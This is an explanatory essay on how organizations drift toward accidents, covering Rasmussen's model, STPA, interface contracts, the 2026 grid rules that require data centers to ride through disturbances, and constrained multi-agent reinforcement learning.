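Organizations rarely begin by clearly stating the unsafe condition. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described what tends to happen instead in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997).

In Rasmussen's model, an organization works within three boundaries, beyond which it goes bankrupt, gives its staff more work than they can manage, or has an accident. Managers look for savings and employees look for easier ways to work, which moves the organization away from the first two boundaries and toward the third. They notice costs and workload every day, but the accident boundary is usually invisible. Backup protection hides it further, because weakening one safeguard has no visible effect while the others still work.

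One of Rasmussen's main cases is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sailed with its bow doors open and capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. The loading ramp at Zeebrugge did not suit the ship, so the crew filled ballast tanks to lower the bow. They were under pressure to leave quickly because of the schedule, and the bridge had no indicator to show the captain whether the doors were closed. Different people had made the decisions about the ship, the port and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable by itself, and nobody could see how they would combine.

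Rasmussen doubted that campaigns against human error would help for long, because the pressure to save money and effort never stops. He recommended making the boundary of safe operation visible and teaching people to work safely near it. His model is qualitative, so an organization cannot use it to measure how close it is to an accident. A drift toward danger is also much easier to trace after an accident than before one.

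Northern Virginia's data centers partly fit the model. Each owner made a cautious choice for its own site, while the amount of demand that could leave the grid at once more than doubled between 2024 and 2026. But NERC had published its review of the first event in January 2025, so the boundary was visible by then, though no binding rule was in place.

### Deriving constraints from control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, built on Rasmussen's work. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts with the losses to prevent and the conditions that lead to them. Analysts then draw the control loops, ask how each control action could be unsafe, and look for the causes.

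Consider a data center and the utility line that supplies it. The losses to prevent are a grid disturbance and a crash of the site's computers. One controller opens and recloses the line, and the other decides when the site switches to backup power. STPA examines four ways in which that switch could be unsafe:

| How the switch is unsafe | Example | Resulting constraint |
|---|---|---|
| It does not happen when needed | Voltage stays low and the computers crash | Switch if the voltage stays outside agreed limits |
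| It happens when not needed | A counter reaches three dips during normal reclosing | Do not switch because of the number of dips alone |
| It happens too early or too late | The site leaves before the utility can clear a fault | Wait at least as long as a normal fault lasts |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The site runs on diesel for hours after the line recovers | Return within a set time after the voltage recovers |

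The next step is to look for the causes. Leveson pays particular attention to a controller's *process model*, its internal picture of the system it controls. The data center's counter treats three dips as a sign of a failing supply because its process model leaves out the utility's reclosing schedule, which Savalia, the Amazon engineer, wanted utilities to publish.

Analyzing one site and one line would still miss the greatest danger, which is dozens of sites switching together. The analysts have to add the grid operator to the diagram. They would then find that the operator must keep the grid stable but may not know the sites' settings and has little power to change them.

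STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is, so it gives little help in deciding which constraints are worth imposing. Its results also depend on which control loops the analysts think to draw.

### Interface contracts

Once the constraints are clear, engineers can write them as an *interface contract* for each unit. The contract states an assumption about what the unit receives and a guarantee about what it passes on. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives a general theory of these contracts. A unit satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. Two units in a row fit together if the first unit's guarantee meets the second's assumption.

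The surge tank from the chemical plant makes a simple example. It takes 10 minutes to fill at maximum flow, and its controller has a gain of 1. Its contract could be:

- **Assumption:** The inflow stays within 25 percentage points of normal.
- **Guarantee:** The level stays within 25 points of its setpoint, and the outflow changes by no more than 5 points a minute.

The worst case is a jump in inflow from the lowest permitted value to the highest, a change of 50 points. The tank limits the resulting change in outflow to at most 5 points a minute. The engineer who designs the distillation column can rely on this limit without studying the reactor upstream. If a technician raises the gain to 10, the level becomes steadier, but the outflow can change by 50 points a minute. This breaks the contract, and a test of the level alone would not detect it.

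Contracts need an extra check when units form a loop. Suppose each of two units guarantees to pass on a disturbance no larger than 1 plus $g$ times the one it receives. If $g$ is less than 1, neither disturbance can exceed

$$\frac{1}{1-g}$$

The limit is 2 when $g = 0.5$, but there is no limit when $g = 1.5$, even if both units keep their promises. The selfish controllers that exchanged plans in the earlier example had $g = 1.5$.

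A contract also guarantees nothing once its assumption fails. The tank's guarantee does not cover a 30-point surge, so someone still has to decide what should happen during one.

### Texas's ride-through rule

Texas has the most detailed of the new rules for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. As ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) records, the state's utility commission approved it on July 9, 2026, and it took effect on August 1. The customer has to keep the site connected through these voltage conditions:

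| Voltage (percent of normal) | Minimum time connected |
|---|---|
| Above 120 | None |
| 110 to 120 | 1 second |
| 90 to 110 | Continuous |
| 80 to 90 | 2 seconds |
| 50 to 80 | 0.5 seconds |
| 35 to 50 | 0.25 seconds |
| Below 35 | 0.15 seconds |

This is much like an interface contract, where the table is the assumption about what the grid delivers and the site's steady demand is the guarantee. ERCOT measures both where the utility delivers power, so owners can largely choose their own equipment behind that point.

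A site can still use its batteries. It may stop drawing power during a deep voltage dip, but its demand must return to at least 90 percent of the earlier level within two seconds after the voltage recovers. The limit is half a second if the site uses a scheme that transfers its computers to backup power. The grid would still lose demand briefly, but not for half an hour or more, as it did in Virginia.

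The rule also forbids a site to disconnect because of the number of dips if it is required to ride through each of them individually. If the site's equipment must count dips, the site has to withstand at least six in 90 seconds. A site that met the Texas rule would therefore have stayed connected throughout the 2024 Virginia fault, whose six brief dips fit within those limits.

The rule is less certain to prevent a second wave of disconnections like the one in July 2026, when high voltage drove more data centers off the grid. Until January 1, 2028, a site may disconnect to protect sensitive equipment if the voltage stays more than 8 percent above normal for at least 5 seconds. If many sites use this exception, the first disconnections could still cause others.

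Frequency limits are easier to meet. Sites must stay connected indefinitely while the frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 hertz, and for 299 seconds when it is somewhat outside that range. During the Virginia events, the frequency never rose above 60.1 hertz.

#### Exemptions and enforcement

The rule exempts sites that were running, or had permission to start, by November 14, 2025. It also exempts some planned sites whose contracts and funding were in place by then. A site loses its exemption if it later makes a large enough change.

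ERCOT justified the rule by citing many unexpected losses of demand since October 2022. Most of those events presumably involved sites that were already running before the cutoff, so the rule mainly keeps the problem from growing.

Utility Dive reports that a site that fails to ride through a disturbance faces no immediate penalty. It has 90 days to find the cause, 90 more to submit a plan, and 180 to carry it out, almost a year in total. ERCOT can order a site to disconnect sooner if it poses an imminent risk.

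### National rules and PJM's proposal

No comparable rule applies nationwide yet. In May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, an alert at its highest level. It lists seven actions for utilities and grid operators, including collecting data centers' backup power settings, studying what would happen if many sites disconnected from the grid at once, and installing fault recorders. Recipients had to report their progress by August 3, but the actions themselves are voluntary.

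These actions would make the danger easier to see, much as Rasmussen recommended, but would not necessarily reduce it. The alert only advises utilities to work with their customers "where possible" to improve ride-through performance up to the limits of the equipment.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, wanted more than voluntary deadlines. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order issued on July 16, gives NERC until December 31 to file the first mandatory standards. NERC must also submit a plan for a second set by March 1, 2027. The order does not specify a size threshold or any ride-through limits.

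NERC can enforce standards only against organizations on its register, so it also proposed adding the owners and operators of large computing sites (NERC, 2026). The first draft standards, in *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (NERC, 2026), cover connection studies, operating data, communications, coordination of protection equipment, and monitoring. None has ride-through in its title, although coordinating protection could affect some of the same settings as a ride-through standard would.

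Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers* reports that a NERC working group had recommended going further, with requirements for ride-through and for how quickly a site may change its demand. In an August presentation, ERCOT (2026) called ride-through a high priority for federal regulators. But FERC has set no date for a binding national requirement, so one will probably come only with the second set of standards, in 2027 or later.

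Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November. PJM was responding partly to a June order in which FERC expressed concern that PJM's terms of service included no ride-through requirements. PJM Inside Lines describes a first version from September that would require large computing sites to stay connected during faults that the grid clears normally.

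PJM (2026) filed its final proposal on November 16. If FERC approves it, new sites will have to comply from January 16, 2027, as a condition of connecting and operating. Existing sites will have until at least January 2028. Covering them matters because PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such demand, and existing sites caused the losses in Virginia.

PJM says complying with its limits would have reduced the effects of the July event. This is plausible because the first wave of departures caused the second.

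| Rule | Who has to act | Size of site | Ride-through requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC alert, May 2026 | Utilities and grid operators | 20 MW or more in the draft definition | Voluntary |
| Texas rule, August 2026 | Data centers and mines | ERCOT's usual threshold for a large load is 75 MW | Binding, mostly for new sites |
| FERC order, July 2026 | NERC | None given | None |
| NERC draft standards, fall 2026 | Site owners and operators | 50 MW or more | None in the titles |
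| PJM proposal, November 2026 | Data centers and mines | 50 MW or more | New and existing sites, if FERC approves |

### The industry's objections

Cost is the most common complaint. In E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, an industry representative estimates that compliance costs $500,000 to $1 million per megawatt. At that rate, a 100 MW site would pay $50 million to $100 million. Even a much lower cost would be a reason to treat existing sites differently from those still being designed.

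A group of large industrial customers also argued that ERCOT has no authority over companies that buy power at retail, and asked it to replace "requirements" with "guidance". ERCOT defended the rule's legality, and the state commission approved it, but opponents could still go to court. The objection raises a fair question about whether a grid operator should be able to dictate how its customers' equipment behaves, although the grid would be no safer if the objection succeeded.

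Other disagreements were about timing. The Data Center Coalition first proposed exempting sites up to January 1, 2027, then up to June 30, 2026. ERCOT kept its cutoff of November 2025. An earlier cutoff protects the grid better but can deny the exemption to companies that have already ordered equipment.

Opponents also doubted that suitable technology was available. Cooper (2026) responds in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to start operating. Cooper runs a company that develops power infrastructure, so he has a commercial interest in such rules. If those sites perform well, they will show that new sites can comply, but not how much it costs to convert old ones.

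### Learning agents with a shared limit

The grid rules tell each site how to behave. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers instead try to have agents learn for themselves how to stay within a limit. The usual formulation is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the agents' joint policy, $r_t$ is their shared reward at step $t$, $c_t$ is a safety cost (such as 1 for each collision), $d$ is the limit, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor.

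A common way to train such agents is to subtract $\lambda c_t$ from the reward and raise $\lambda$ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. Because this adjusts the penalty by trial and error, the agents may break the limit many times during training before $\lambda$ is high enough.

Agents that learn at the same time can also break a safety limit together, even if each agent's change would have been safe alone. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by updating the agents one after another, so that each update accounts for the earlier ones. In simulations where several agents controlled different parts of one robot, the method satisfied the safety limits and earned rewards comparable to those of strong methods that ignored the limits.

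The formula limits only the average loss, which is a serious weakness for shared systems. In the earlier example of sixty data centers, a limit of 300 MW on the average loss would allow the sites to leave either independently or all at once.

In *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) require zero violations instead. They found that methods based on the usual formulation trained unstably under this stricter requirement. Their method sets a limit $z$ on the task cost and trains the agents to minimize whichever is larger, the worst safety violation or the amount by which the task cost exceeds $z$. It then looks for the smallest limit that the agents can meet safely. The method performed best overall across eight simulated tasks, and the researchers also tested it on small quadcopters.

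Another approach is to check actions before they happen. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) uses a program called a *shield* that replaces any unsafe joint action with a safe one. This prevents violations even during training, if the shield's model of the world is right. But the number of joint actions grows very quickly as agents are added. Ten agents with five possible moves each have almost 10 million combinations. The researchers therefore also tested several smaller shields, each responsible for some of the agents at any moment, which handled larger groups better.

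All three methods need someone to define the unsafe condition first. For simulated robots, the obvious condition is a collision, but there is no such simple test for a group of office agents that share calendars, files and customers.

### What the rules leave out

The grid rules mainly cover sites that disconnect during a fault. Data centers can also disturb the grid by changing their demand quickly during normal operation, which ride-through limits do not prevent. PJM has postponed its limits on such changes. ERCOT plans separate rules for other kinds of large customers, whose equipment may also disconnect during faults.

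Size thresholds leave another gap. NERC's draft definition in May covered sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60 kilovolts or more. In August, NERC raised the thresholds to 50 MW and 100 kilovolts, according to Ampyx Cyber's *NERC Computational Load Registration*. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) describes an October version that kept the higher thresholds. Sixty sites of 45 MW would each fall below the threshold but could together drop 2,700 MW, nearly as much as the first wave in July.

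A threshold also gives developers a reason to divide a large project into smaller ones, so how well it works depends on what counts as a single site. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, adds a second test. A site above 50 MW counts as a computational load only if its computing equipment uses at least 25 MW (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). This avoids burdening a factory that has a small server room, but it also gives developers another threshold to stay below.

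Uniform rules can be too strict as well as too loose. A lone 60 MW data center in a rural area has to meet the same standard as one of the many in northern Virginia, although its disconnection would affect the grid far less. A grid operator could set different limits for each place, but it would have to revise them whenever a new site opened nearby, and existing owners might then face an expensive upgrade because of someone else's project. A uniform rule, though wasteful in some places, gives builders a fixed target.

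Someone also has to monitor the total. ERCOT expects to spend $600,000 to $750,000 a year on staff for its rule, which is little compared with the cost of a blackout. ERCOT can examine each failure and disconnect a site if necessary. When AI agents from different companies use the same online service, there is often no operator with a similar role. The service's owner can limit each agent's requests, but may not know that the same agents are overloading another company's system.
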